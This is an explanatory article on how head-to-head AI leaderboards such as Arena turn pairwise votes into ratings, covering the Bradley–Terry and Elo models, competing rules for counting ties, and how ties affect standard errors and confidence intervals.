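# Ties, small samples and uncertainty in head-to-head rankings of AI models

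## How do head-to-head results become a ranking?

A head-to-head ranking orders competitors by the results of games between pairs of them. Chess has worked this way for more than sixty years, and AI developers have relied on the same approach since 2023. Two AI models answer the same request, and a judge, either a person or another AI system, picks the better answer. A statistical formula then turns many such results into a single number for each model, its rating. The method suits requests that have no answer key. Nobody can mark a cover letter or a bedtime story right or wrong, but most readers can say which of two they prefer.

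The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, a public website where anyone can put a question to two AI models at once. UC Berkeley researchers in a group called LMSYS opened it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. The project became a company in 2025 and went by LMArena until 2026, when it shortened the name because it had grown beyond language models, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. All three names appear in the literature for the same project.

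### One game on Arena

A game begins when a user types a prompt. The site draws two AI models and shows their answers side by side, revealing the models' names only after the user votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the platform offers no ready-made prompts because its designers wanted questions that resemble real use. A user who cannot pick a winner can continue the conversation with both models and, if still unsure, choose "tie" or "both are bad".

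Arena draws a new pair of AI models after each vote, even within the same chat. Votes cast while the models' names are visible do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, publicly available models are typically equally likely to be drawn, with some adjustments, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard.

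Since May 2026, Arena has also collected votes by turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles partway through. It discards battles where the user skips the vote, so this second stream contains no ties. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two biases in these votes. The answer on the left had an advantage, and so did any AI model from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects alongside the ratings and removes them.

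By January 2024 the platform had about 240,000 votes on some 50 AI models. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 AI models, and the top three ratings were 1,527, 1,520 and 1,512. Angelopoulos, the chief executive, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the whole platform had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026, including those for its many other leaderboards, which cover areas such as images, video, coding and search.

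The 427 AI models on Arena form 90,951 possible pairs, so nine million votes average only about a hundred per pair. Many pairs have never been compared, because Arena retires old models from battle as newer ones arrive. A table of who beat whom would therefore have many gaps, and putting every model on one list requires inferring how A would do against C from how each did against B.

### The Bradley–Terry model

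The usual tool for this is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor a single positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A competitor with strength 2 beats a competitor with strength 1 two-thirds of the time. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 20 and 10 give the same prediction.

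Nobody observes strengths directly, so one has to work back to them from the results. For any proposed set of strengths, the formula gives the probability of the exact wins and losses that occurred. Statisticians call this the likelihood:

L = product over all pairs of P(i beats j)^(wins of i over j) × P(j beats i)^(wins of j over i)

Fitting the rating model means finding the strengths that maximize L. At that maximum, the number of wins the formula predicts for each competitor equals the number it actually won.

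Leaderboards rarely print the strengths themselves. They convert them to the Elo scale, which comes from the chess rating system of the same name:

rating = constant + (400 / ln 10) × ln(strength) ≈ constant + 173.7 × ln(strength)

On this scale the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of 70 points means a win rate of about 60%. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) describes Arena's practice of multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000 as purely cosmetic. (The multiplier of 400 applies to base-10 logarithms; with natural logarithms it becomes 173.7.) Because the added constant is arbitrary, a rating of 1,527 means nothing on its own. In November 2026, first place was 7 points ahead of second, which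 means the leader should win about 51 games in 100 against the runner-up. Fifteenth place was 34 points below first, which corresponds to about 55 wins in 100 for the leader.

A small example shows what the fitting does. Suppose three AI models play 100 games per pair, with no ties.

| Pair | Result | Win rate after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60 | 56.7% for A |
| B against C | B wins 60 | 56.7% for B |
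| A against C | A wins 60 | 63.3% for A |

The best-fitting strengths are 1.312 for A, 1 for B and 0.762 for C. With the constant at 1,000, the ratings are 1,047, 1,000 and 953. A won 120 games, which matches the total expected from the fitted rates, 56.7 wins against B and 63.3 against C. Under the formula, these results are more than 200 times as probable with the fitted strengths as with equal ones.

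Yet the fitted win rates don't exactly match the results in any row of the table, and no choice of strengths could make them all match. If A beats B 60% of the time, A's odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C at the same rate, the formula gives A odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 against C, a win rate of 69%, but A won only 60% of those games. The fit is a compromise, and real preference data will usually need one too, because the qualities that win votes against one opponent may not win them against another.

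### Elo's game-by-game update

Chess federations do not normally refit everything after each tournament. Under the method named after Arpad Elo, each player carries a current rating, and every game nudges it:

new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score)

The score is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. The expected score comes from the Elo-scale formula above, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. The method is attractive because the only ratings it needs are the two players' current ones. It also lets a rating follow an improving player, since recent games count more than old ones. It makes sense to use a larger K for newcomers than for veterans, so the US Chess Federation ties K to a player's experience.

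The drawback of Elo ratings is that they depend on the order of the games. If AI models A and B both start at 1,000, with K = 32, and A wins the first game, A rises to 1,016 and B drops to 984. If B then wins the second game, it gains 17.5 points rather than 16 because it was rated lower than A. The ratings end at 998.5 for A and 1,001.5 for B. If the games had been played in the opposite order, A would have finished ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal ratings because each won one game.

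More games do not remove this fluctuation. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that the benefit and the drawback of the game-by-game score is that "it never converges". Suppose a competitor's true strength never changes and it keeps meeting evenly matched opponents whose ratings are exactly right. Each game moves its rating up or down by about K/2, while the pull back towards the true value is weak. The two effects balance when the rating's standard deviation is roughly 9.3 × √K points, which is 53 points at K = 32 and 19 points at K = 4. These figures are the same after a thousand games or a million, and both are much larger than a 7-point lead.

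### Why Chatbot Arena changed method in December 2023

Chatbot Arena launched with Elo's update, but its ratings varied considerably. LMSYS, which ran the site, wrote in its December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update that it could not find a K that kept the list steady while letting new AI models climb quickly. It first tried shuffling all the votes into 1,000 random orders, running Elo's update through each, and combining the results, which gave stable ratings. But LMSYS also used the spread across those runs as its measure of uncertainty. That spread reflected how much a single run varied, so the published ranges were too wide for the combined ratings.

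The better remedy was to drop the game-by-game method. LMSYS gave two reasons why AI models, unlike chess players, don't need it. All the votes sit in one database, so the organisers don't have to update ratings piecemeal, and an AI model with fixed weights does not improve or get tired, so there is no reason to favour recent games. LMSYS therefore fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, which makes their order irrelevant. To measure uncertainty, it used the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and refitting the model to see how much the ratings moved. The ranking hardly changed, but the uncertainty ranges improved and were now visibly wider for newly added AI models with few votes.

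After the change, the ranking depended more on the assumption that an AI model stays the same. A company can alter a hosted model without telling anyone, so LMSYS stopped pooling the votes for different versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. It rated the March 2023 version 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win rate. LMSYS was cautious about the gap because the users might have changed between the two periods and the older version had never faced the newer competitors. It began collecting votes on the March version again, and after 1,000 new votes that version was still performing well.

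Chiang and colleagues added a further correction in 2024. When the formula fits imperfectly, the ratings depend on which pairs met most often, and Chatbot Arena was then deliberately collecting more votes on closely matched pairs. In the three-way example above, if A and C play 1,000 games instead of 100 and A still wins 60%, the win rates stay the same, but the fit moves towards the A–C result and A's lead over B shrinks from 47 points to 37. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by one over the probability of drawing that pair. Weighting of this kind restores the lead to 47 in the example.

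LMArena now computes its leaderboards with Arena-Rank, a free Python package it wrote. The package was first released on 18 December 2025, according to PyPI's *recent updates for arena-rank* (2025). According to LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announcement, the code fits the Bradley–Terry model, uses reweighting to treat AI models with fewer battles fairly, and can include terms for features of an answer, such as style. It calculates uncertainty from a formula instead of the bootstrap, which helps make it more than 30 times as fast as the old code. The company publishes only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check the method but cannot recompute the live ranking.

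### Standard errors and confidence intervals

LMArena demonstrated the package on a public set of about 140,000 votes from 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with a rating of 1,124. Another batch of the same number of votes, from similar users with similar prompts, would have given a slightly higher or lower rating. The standard error, here 3.3 points, is the typical size of that chance difference.

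A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96) either side of the estimate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it ran from 1,117.6 to 1,130.5. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times, with a new batch of votes and a new interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rating. To say that the true rating has a 95% chance of lying in this particular interval, one would also need an assumption about how strong the AI model was likely to be before the games.

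An earlier preview of the same AI model had a standard error of 8.1 and an interval from 1,082 to 1,113.8, which ends below the final version's interval. OpenAI's o3 and ChatGPT-4o scored 1,079.4 and 1,078.1, and their intervals overlapped almost completely, so their order was close to chance. Arena now uses such intervals to calculate a rank spread, the range of places an AI model might hold.

### Ties, few games and dependent games

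The Bradley–Terry formula allows only two outcomes, but Arena's voting page offers more. In 2023 LMSYS used the half-point rule, which counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Other rating models give ties their own probability. The choice affects what a rating gap means. When both AI models answer a prompt perfectly, a tie may reveal more about the prompt than about either of them.

Small samples are a problem even on a site with millions of votes. The text leaderboard averages about 43,000 votes per AI model, but a new model can join with little more than 1,000, and the public wants to know its rank that week. A team testing two versions of its own product against each other may have a few hundred comparisons in total.

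The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the votes together, which is valid only if the votes are independent. Arena invites people to vote as often as they like, and in January 2024 its 243,329 votes came from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. A user who prefers long answers brings that preference to every vote, so ten votes from that user hold less information than ten votes from ten different people.

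## How can a rating model count a tie?

The Bradley–Terry formula divides all the probability between a win for A and a win for B, so it leaves none for a tie. Yet Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, report that ties make up more than a third of Chatbot Arena's data. Statisticians faced the same problem long before chatbots. A Virginia Polytechnic thesis, *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), describes the methods then in use. Some did not let judges declare a tie, and others ignored ties or divided them between the two competitors, equally or at random.

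One record is enough to compare the options. A plays B 100 times, wins 40, loses 25 and ties 35.

### Dropping ties

The simplest option is to throw the 35 ties away. That leaves 65 decisive games, of which A won 61.5%, and the Elo gap is

400 × log10(40 / 25) ≈ 82 points

Dropping ties treats them as no evidence about which model is stronger. That is reasonable if the question is which model wins when there is a winner, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know how much the choice between the models matters. Suppose two models tie 9,000 times in 10,000 and split the rest 600 to 400. With ties dropped, the leader is 70 points ahead, the same gap as if it had won 60 of every 100 games and lost the other 40. But someone who switched to the leader would get a better answer in 6% of cases and a worse one in 4%.

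### The half-point rule

Under the half-point rule, A's 40 wins and 35 ties make 57.5 points out of 100, so the gap is

400 × log10(57.5 / 42.5) ≈ 52.5 points

In the log-likelihood, a tie counts as half the logarithm of A's chance of winning plus half the logarithm of B's. This is a convenient device and not a true probability for the data, because no game ends in half a win. It works because, when the likelihood is maximized, each competitor's predicted points equal the points it scored.

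The half-point rule therefore estimates an expected score, and for a single pair it does so regardless of why the ties occur. Its drawback is that the rating gap shrinks as ties become more common. If A wins 40 decisive games for every 25 it loses, the gap is 73 points when 10% of games are ties and 32 points when 60% are.

When a rating counts a tie as half a win, the win rate calculated from it is a score that includes half the ties. If about a third of Arena's votes are still ties, the leader's score of 51 in 100 against the runner-up in November 2026 could mean 34 wins, 32 losses and 34 ties.

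### Rao and Kupper's threshold

In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model so that a judge could express no preference. Agresti (1992) gives the example of wine-tasters who compare brands of chardonnay two at a time, and a taster might not be able to tell two brands apart.

Suppose that in every game the judge perceives a gap in quality, made up of the true gap plus random noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model the judge picks A whenever the perceived gap favours A, however slightly. Rao and Kupper add a threshold. When the perceived gap falls below it in either direction, the judge calls a tie. With strengths a and b, and a tie parameter θ that is at least 1,

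P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(B wins) = b / (b + θa)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

When θ = 1, the threshold is zero, so ties have zero probability and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. A larger θ makes an outright win less likely for each side, as if its opponent were θ times as strong.

In the example record, the odds that A wins rather than ties or loses are 40 to 60, so a/(θb) = 2/3. The odds that B wins are 25 to 75, so b/(θa) = 1/3. Multiplying the two equations gives θ² = 4.5, and dividing them gives (a/b)² = 2. So θ is 2.12 and A is 1.414 times as strong as B, a gap of 60 points. On the same scale, the threshold θ is 131 points, so the judge calls a tie unless the perceived gap is larger.

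Glenn and David had published the same idea in 1960, with noise that follows a normal curve instead of the logistic curve behind Bradley–Terry. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin and Firth, 2024) sets out this kind of model and applies it to English football, with an extra term for home advantage. Without that term, A wins with probability Φ(m − g) and loses with probability Φ(−m − g), where m is the gap in strength, g the threshold, and Φ the cumulative normal curve. The example record gives m = 0.211 and g = 0.464. A judge with no threshold would then prefer A 58.3% of the time, which is a lead of 58.5 points on the Elo scale. Normal and logistic noise rarely produce very different ratings, and here they differ by less than 2 points.

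### Davidson's formula

Davidson's 1970 rating model has no threshold. It treats the tie as a third possible outcome with a weight of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, √(ab):

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(B wins) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

The tie parameter ν sets how often ties occur. The chance of a tie is ν/(2 + ν) when two competitors are equally strong, and it falls as their strengths move apart. Using the geometric mean √(ab) preserves the rule that only the ratio of strengths matters. If both strengths double, so does √(ab), and all three probabilities stay the same.

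Dividing the first formula by the second cancels ν, so the odds of a win against a loss are a/b, whatever the tie rate. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, counts this as an attraction of Davidson's formula, because adding ties does not distort the comparison of wins and losses. In the example, a/b must be 40/25 = 1.6, so Davidson's gap is 82 points, the same as with ties dropped. The tie parameter ν is 35/√(40 × 25), or 1.107. As a check, if b = 1, the weights are 1.6 for a win, 1 for a loss and 1.4 for a tie, which add up to 4 and give 40%, 25% and 35%.

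### Why one record gives several ratings

| Rule | Gap (Elo points) | Standard error | Implied split of the 35 ties, A–B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-point | 52.5 | 28.2 | 17.5–17.5 |
| Glenn–David | 58.5 | 31.5 | 18.3–16.7 |
| Rao–Kupper | 60.2 | 32.4 | 18.6–16.4 |
| Davidson | 81.6 | 44.3 | 21.5–13.5 |
| Ties dropped | 81.6 | 44.3 | 21.5–13.5 |

These gaps don't estimate a common quantity, so none is more accurate than another. Rao–Kupper, Glenn–David and Davidson all reproduce the 40, 25 and 35 exactly, because each has two adjustable numbers and the record has only two free proportions. We therefore can't tell from a single pair which model is right, and comparing their fit takes several competitors. What a tie between AI models means is a separate question.

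The methods differ in what they imply would happen if the judge had to pick a winner in every tied game. The half-point rule corresponds to tossing a coin. Under Rao and Kupper's threshold, the judge would follow a leaning too small to mention, which would slightly favour the stronger side. Davidson's formula follows Luce's choice axiom, under which removing an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. Without the option of a tie, the tied games would therefore split 40 to 25, like the decisive ones.

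The last column therefore gives A a win rate of 57.5%, 58.3%, 58.6% or 61.5% in a world without ties, depending on the rule, and the Elo gap is that win rate on another scale. The evidence for A's lead is about equally strong under every rule, at 1.8 to 1.9 standard errors, because the rules that widen the gap also increase its uncertainty.

For closely matched competitors there is a handy conversion. If t is the share of ties,

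half-point gap ≈ (1 − t) × Davidson gap ≈ (1 − t²) × Rao–Kupper gap

When a third of games are tied, the rating gap between two AI models is about 1.5 times as large under the Davidson model as it is when each tie counts as half a win, and about 1.13 times as large under Rao–Kupper. At a tie rate of 60%, the factors are 2.5 and 1.56. So a 20-point lead on one leaderboard and a 30-point lead on another may come from the same votes. Changing a leaderboard's tie rule changes every gap, even if no AI model has improved.

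The tie rule can also change the size of a research finding. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to test whether votes between closely related models are more lopsided than the ratings predict. For two versions of the same AI model, they estimated that the rating gap had to be stretched by a factor of 1.37 to match the votes with ties dropped, 1.21 under a version of Davidson's formula and 1.19 under the half-point rule. Leaving "both are bad" votes out of the ties in Davidson's formula raised its factor to 1.43. All four factors are above 1, so the effect appears under every rule, but its size for version pairs depends heavily on how ties are counted. For models of different sizes in the same generation, the factor was 1.26 with ties dropped, 1.23 under Davidson's formula and 1.10 under the half-point rule.

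### When the order flips

The choice of rule can change which model is ahead, as well as the size of its lead. Suppose A and B each play 100 games against the same opponent, C. A wins 30, loses 10 and ties 60. B wins 62, loses 38 and never ties.

B leads A on points, 62 to 60, but A has won 75% of its decisive games against C, compared with 62% for B. A usually ties with C, while B often beats C and often loses to it.

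| Rule | A's lead over C | B's lead over C | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-point | 70 | 85 | B |
| Ties dropped | 191 | 85 | A |
| Davidson, one tie parameter for all | 102 | 124 | B |
| Rao–Kupper, one threshold for all | 64 | 123 | B |

The Davidson row is correct, even though the win-to-loss odds in that formula ignore ties and A's odds are clearly better. The model has a single tie parameter for all competitors, and the fitted tie rate is about 30% for both A and B, although A tied 60% of its games and B none. Each win puts a factor of a into the numerator of the likelihood and each tie a factor of √a, so a competitor's estimated strength depends on its wins plus half its ties. At the maximum, predicted points equal actual points, just as under the half-point rule. Competitors that have played the same opponents equally often therefore rank by points.

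Davidson's formula matches the drop-ties result only when every pair has its own tie parameter, or when a shared parameter describes all the pairs well. Bakshi and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the tie parameter depend on how two AI models are related and on each one's tendency to tie. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025), a paper on chess, argues against fitting the strengths and the draw parameter together. It proposes estimating the strengths first, then holding them fixed while estimating how often draws occur, so that the draw parameter cannot affect the strength estimates.

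With 100 games each, neither order is certain. B's lead on points is about 0.35 standard errors, and A's lead in decisive games is about 1.45. More games would not settle the order. With a hundred times as many in the same proportions, the leads would be about 3.5 and 14.5 standard errors, both far beyond chance but still in opposite directions. To rank the two, someone has to decide whether a competitor that seldom loses is better than one that often wins.

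This example is extreme, and real rankings are usually more stable. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark of systems that generate video with sound, ranked its systems in 12 ways, combining Davidson, Rao–Kupper and half-point fits with different choices about which comparisons to include, and got the same order every time. Stoica and colleagues compared 30 rating models on Chatbot Arena data, including several versions of Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson. The Kendall correlations between rankings were all about 96% or higher, and a correlation of 96% means that two rankings put 98 in 100 pairs of competitors in the same order. The rankings were similar at the top and differed more further down. Two competitors can switch places only if their scores are close and their tie rates are quite different.

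### Ties make the score less variable

Ties also affect the confidence interval. In a game that can only end in a win or a loss, the result is either 1 or 0, and its variance is s(1 − s), where s is the average score. This is the variance of a biased coin toss. A tie scores ½, which is close to the average in an even match, so games with ties vary less. If t is the share of ties,

variance of the score per game = s(1 − s) − t/4

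In the first record, A's score is s = 0.575 and the share of ties is t = 0.35. The coin-toss formula gives a variance of 0.244, but the correct variance is 0.244 − 0.0875 = 0.157. Dividing the variance by the number of games and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.040 for A's score, compared with 0.049 from the coin-toss formula. On the Elo scale, that is 28 points instead of 35.

| Calculation | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
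|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 35.1 points | −16 to 121 |
| With ties counted correctly | 28.2 points | −3 to 108 |

The naive interval is about 25% too wide. With 100 games, it is as wide as a correct interval would be with 64, so a team that relied on it would collect roughly half as many games again as it needed. For an evenly matched pair, it is too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − t), where t is the share of games that are ties. That factor is 1.22 when a third of games are ties and 1.58 when 60% are.

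This problem arises with the half-point rule. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models give ties a probability, so their ordinary standard errors already allow for ties, provided the model's formula is right. The half-point rule uses a likelihood meant for wins and losses, so its standard error treats each game as a coin toss. Someone who keeps the half-point rating should replace that standard error, and there are two usual ways to do so.

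### The bootstrap and the sandwich variance

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated random draws from the real results, so no one has to work out how ties affect the variance. For the first record, a draw of 100 might contain 43 wins, 22 losses and 35 ties, for a score of 0.605. After a few thousand draws, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.040, which is correct because each draw includes ties at roughly their actual rate.

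The results of a bootstrap depend on what it redraws. Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* describes rewriting LMSYS's code to cut the time for 100 bootstrap rounds from 19 minutes to 8 seconds. The data had about 1.7 million votes but only 22,000 distinct combinations of two AI models and a result, so Clayton stored each combination once, with a count. A first attempt drew at random from the 22,000 combinations and gave very different results, because all the votes for a combination were included or omitted together. The working version draws new counts for all the combinations at once, which has the same effect as drawing the votes one by one.

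The sandwich variance, also called the robust variance, gets to the same place with a formula. It compares what the rating model assumes about the spread of results with the spread that actually occurred. For two competitors it is

variance of the log-odds = (actual squared misses per game) / (n × [s(1 − s)]²)

A miss is the result minus the prediction. In the example, each of A's 40 wins misses the prediction of 0.575 by 0.425, each of the 25 losses by 0.575, and each of the 35 ties by only 0.075. The squared misses add up to 15.69, or 0.157 per game. Putting that into the formula gives a variance of 0.0263 for the log-odds, whose square root is 0.162, or 28.2 points on the Elo scale. The naive formula assumes that the squared misses average 0.244. If they did, both formulas would give the same result.

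With many competitors, the same calculation uses matrices. One competitor's rating has to be fixed first, because only differences between ratings matter. The matrix H adds up p(1 − p) over all games, where p is the predicted score, and M adds up the squared differences between actual and predicted scores. Each game contributes only to the entries for its two competitors. The variance is H⁻¹ M H⁻¹, called a sandwich because M sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the games carry weights, as Arena's do, each game's contribution is multiplied by its weight in H and by the square of its weight in M, so the variance accounts for the weights as well as the ties.

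In its 2024 paper, LMSYS gave a broader reason to use the sandwich variance, which is that it remains valid in large samples even when real win rates do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The interval then describes the ratings that would best fit an unlimited number of votes. LMSYS tried both methods in simulations and chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples. The simulated intervals contained the true value about as often as they should have, with either 4 or 20 AI models. The paper deals mainly with wins and losses, but LMSYS says the method also applies to ties.

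In these forms, both methods still assume that the games are independent.

### How Arena's code handles ties

LMSYS's published code for the old leaderboard applied the half-point rule to both "tie" and "both are bad" votes. The fitting library accepted only wins and losses, so the code entered every vote twice, recording an A win as two A wins and a tie as one win for each model. Clayton explains that this doesn't change the best-fitting ratings.

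Copying every vote would change a naive standard error. The doubled table for the first record has 200 rows, and the coin-toss formula applied to it would give 24.8 points, below the correct 28.2. LMSYS avoided this by running the bootstrap on the original votes and copying them afterwards. Clayton's faster version made no copies and scored each vote 0.5 unless the user had picked a side, in which case it scored the vote 1 or 0.

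Not every dataset treats "both are bad" as a tie. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of one of the public vote sets, scores a win 1, a tie 0.5, and either a loss or "both are bad" 0. That suits a study of how often users were satisfied, but it would distort a ranking, because a "both are bad" vote then counts as a loss for whichever AI model has its wins coded as 1. If 15 of the 35 ties in the first record were "both are bad", A's average would drop from 0.575 to 0.50. If B's wins were coded as 1 instead, B would score 0.35, which implies 0.65 for A.

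LMArena describes the intervals in its current package, Arena-Rank, only as "closed-form" and does not give the formula. It could be the sandwich variance, which LMSYS had already adopted in 2024, or the coin-toss variance, since both are closed-form. If the package used the coin-toss formula and a third of the votes behind Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating were ties, the published standard error of 3.3 points was too large and should have been about 2.7.

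Since May 2026, Arena has also collected votes from ordinary chats, and these votes include no ties. If people skip the vote mostly when they see no difference, these votes follow the drop-ties rule, while the rest of the leaderboard may still follow the half-point rule. On the first record, the drop-ties rule gives 82 points and the half-point rule gives 52. A pooled rating would fall between the two, at a point that depends on how many of a pair's votes came from each source.

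## What does a tie between two AI models mean?

Rao and Kupper's formula and Davidson's both assume that a tie is most likely between competitors of equal strength. A tie therefore counts as evidence that the two are close, and it pulls their ratings together. Both formulas also assume that the tie rate depends only on the gap between the competitors, so two equal beginners should tie as often as two equal masters. The assumption that only the gap matters is wrong in chess, and the assumption that ties are most likely between equals is also doubtful on Arena.

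### Draws between strong chess players

Glickman first looked at 19,453 games from international tournaments between 1995 and 2007, keeping only those where the players' ratings were within 200 points of each other. For a given rating gap, draws became more common as the players' average rating rose. He suggests that strong players make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralising each other's plans.

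He then wrote this pattern into Davidson's formula by replacing the draw's weight of ν√(ab) with a new one:

weight of a draw = ν × (√(ab))^(1 + β)

If β is zero, this is Davidson's formula. If β is positive, equal players draw more often the stronger they are. Another term gives White, the player who moves first, an advantage that can also vary with strength.

Glickman fitted the formula to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open between 2006 and 2019. The tournament attracts players of very different skill levels and in each round pairs those with similar scores so far, which tends to produce mismatches early and close games later. The 6,075 entrants played about eight games each. Glickman treated anyone who returned in a later year as a new player, because strength changes over time.

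He fitted six versions of the rating model, each with and without the players' pre-tournament ratings. He compared them using the deviance information criterion, which is higher when a model fits badly or uses more parameters. Lower is better, and a difference of more than 2 or 3 points usually counts as support for the lower-scoring version.

| White's advantage | Draw rate varies with strength | Score using earlier ratings | Score ignoring them |
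|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with strength | Yes | 43,821 | 53,686 |
| None | Yes | 43,956 | 54,254 |
| Constant | Yes | 44,086 | 54,772 |
| Varies with strength | No | 44,553 | 54,593 |
| None | No | 44,713 | 54,121 |
| Constant | No | 44,658 | 54,927 |

When the fit uses earlier ratings, all three versions with a varying draw rate beat all three without one, by at least 467 points. When the fit leaves those ratings out, the full version still comes first, but the version with no White advantage does better with a fixed draw rate than with a varying one. The scores look noisier than the 2-or-3-point rule allows for. For example, in the upper half of the table, having no White advantage beats having a constant one, even though White has a clear advantage in the games.

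The estimate of β is steadier evidence. It is 0.120, with a 95% interval from 0.103 to 0.138. Leaving White's advantage aside, two equal players of strength s draw with probability

νs^β / (2 + νs^β)

where ν is 0.624. A US Chess rating of 1,500 corresponds to s = 1 and gives a draw probability of 23.8%. At a rating of 1,847, which is 2 on Glickman's logarithmic scale of strength, the probability is 28.4%. At 2,195 it is 33.5%.

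A 200-point gap between two players only slightly lowers their chance of a draw. If their ratings average 1,500, the formula gives a 21.1% chance, so a draw is only 1.13 times as likely between equally rated players as between these two. Even in chess, one draw is weak evidence that two players are equally good.

In chess, White wins 54.5% of decisive games between equal players rated 1,500, an advantage of about 32 rating points. Between equal players rated 1,847, White wins 55.4%, or about 38 points, but the 95% interval for this increase starts at zero. Arena has a similar position effect for the left-hand answer in votes from ordinary chats.

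On Arena, two AI models answer the same prompt separately, and a tie is a voter's judgment of the two answers. A chess draw, by contrast, comes from two players responding to each other's moves. A tie on Arena can mean that the answers are equally good, that the prompt was too easy to separate the models, or that the voter could not tell which answer was better.

### Ties and "both are bad"

Arena voters who don't pick a winner can choose "tie" or "both are bad". In Arena's public log of 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, voters chose "tie" 18.7% of the time and "both are bad" 17.0%, so 35.7% of votes had no winner (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*).

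These two figures probably explain why Stoica and colleagues report different tie rates in their paper and their slides. The paper counts 20.4% ties among 1.37 million votes, while the slides put ties at over a third of the data. Adding the two kinds of vote gives more than a third. Leaving out "both are bad" votes gives 22.5%, which is close to the paper's figure but not equal to it, so the paper's votes probably went through some other filter as well.

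Ties therefore make up about a fifth or a third of the votes on Arena, depending on what counts as a tie. Davidson's formula gives gaps between closely matched AI models about 1.25 times as large as the half-point rule does if a fifth of the votes are ties, and about 1.5 times as large if a third are.

Chen and colleagues followed the same pairs of AI models from month to month, using 1.26 million votes between models that do not change, such as dated versions and models with published weights. The share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), while the share of ties did not change. Among voters who picked a side in 2024, the stronger model won about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

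The researchers conclude that people became harder to please as AI improved. The rise appears within votes from the same network address and remains after controlling for the prompt's language, topic and difficulty. The typical vote came from a pair that was in the log for only about two months, so the trend depends on many overlapping pairs. But the share rose in all fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

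This drift affects ratings that count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose 64% of a pair's votes are decisive and the stronger AI model wins two-thirds of those. If every undecided vote counts as half a win for each model, the rating gap is 75 points. If the share of "both are bad" votes then rises by 7.8 percentage points and the decisive share falls by the same amount, the gap shrinks to 66 points, although neither model has changed. If both kinds of undecided vote are left out, the gap is 120 points before and after.

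"Both are bad" is also more common between weak AI models, whereas draws in chess are more common between strong players. It made up 20.4% of votes in the weakest third of pairs and 14.5% in the strongest third. Head-to-head ratings can't record that both models were bad, because lowering both ratings by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged.

*CoArena* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that operate computers, records "both unacceptable" as a separate label because it is a judgement of quality, but counts it as a tie in the rating because it expresses no preference. The separate label keeps the information available for other uses, but the drift can still affect the rating.

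### Do ties depend on the prompt?

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a tie on Arena mostly reflects the prompt. Any two AI models will handle a very easy request, and if a question has one right answer, both are likely to give it. They used three public sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on 55 text models, 24,000 on 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 on 17 models that handle images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were ties. This is close to Arena's combined share of "tie" and "both are bad" votes, so the paper's figure probably includes both.

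Their main experiment went through the votes in order. Before each vote, a rating system predicted the result from the current ratings. It predicted a tie if the two expected scores were within a set margin. After the vote, it updated the ratings. The researchers then repeated the run without updating the ratings after ties, but still scored the predictions for those votes.

Skipping the tie updates raised accuracy by an average of 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. For the Bradley–Terry version on the web-search votes, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. For comparison, always forecasting a tie would be right 30% to 40% of the time.

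Accuracy measures only whether the outcome the system forecast as most likely happened. Forecasts of 51% and 95% count the same, so accuracy cannot show whether rating gaps are the right size. The choice of tie rule mainly changes the size of those gaps.

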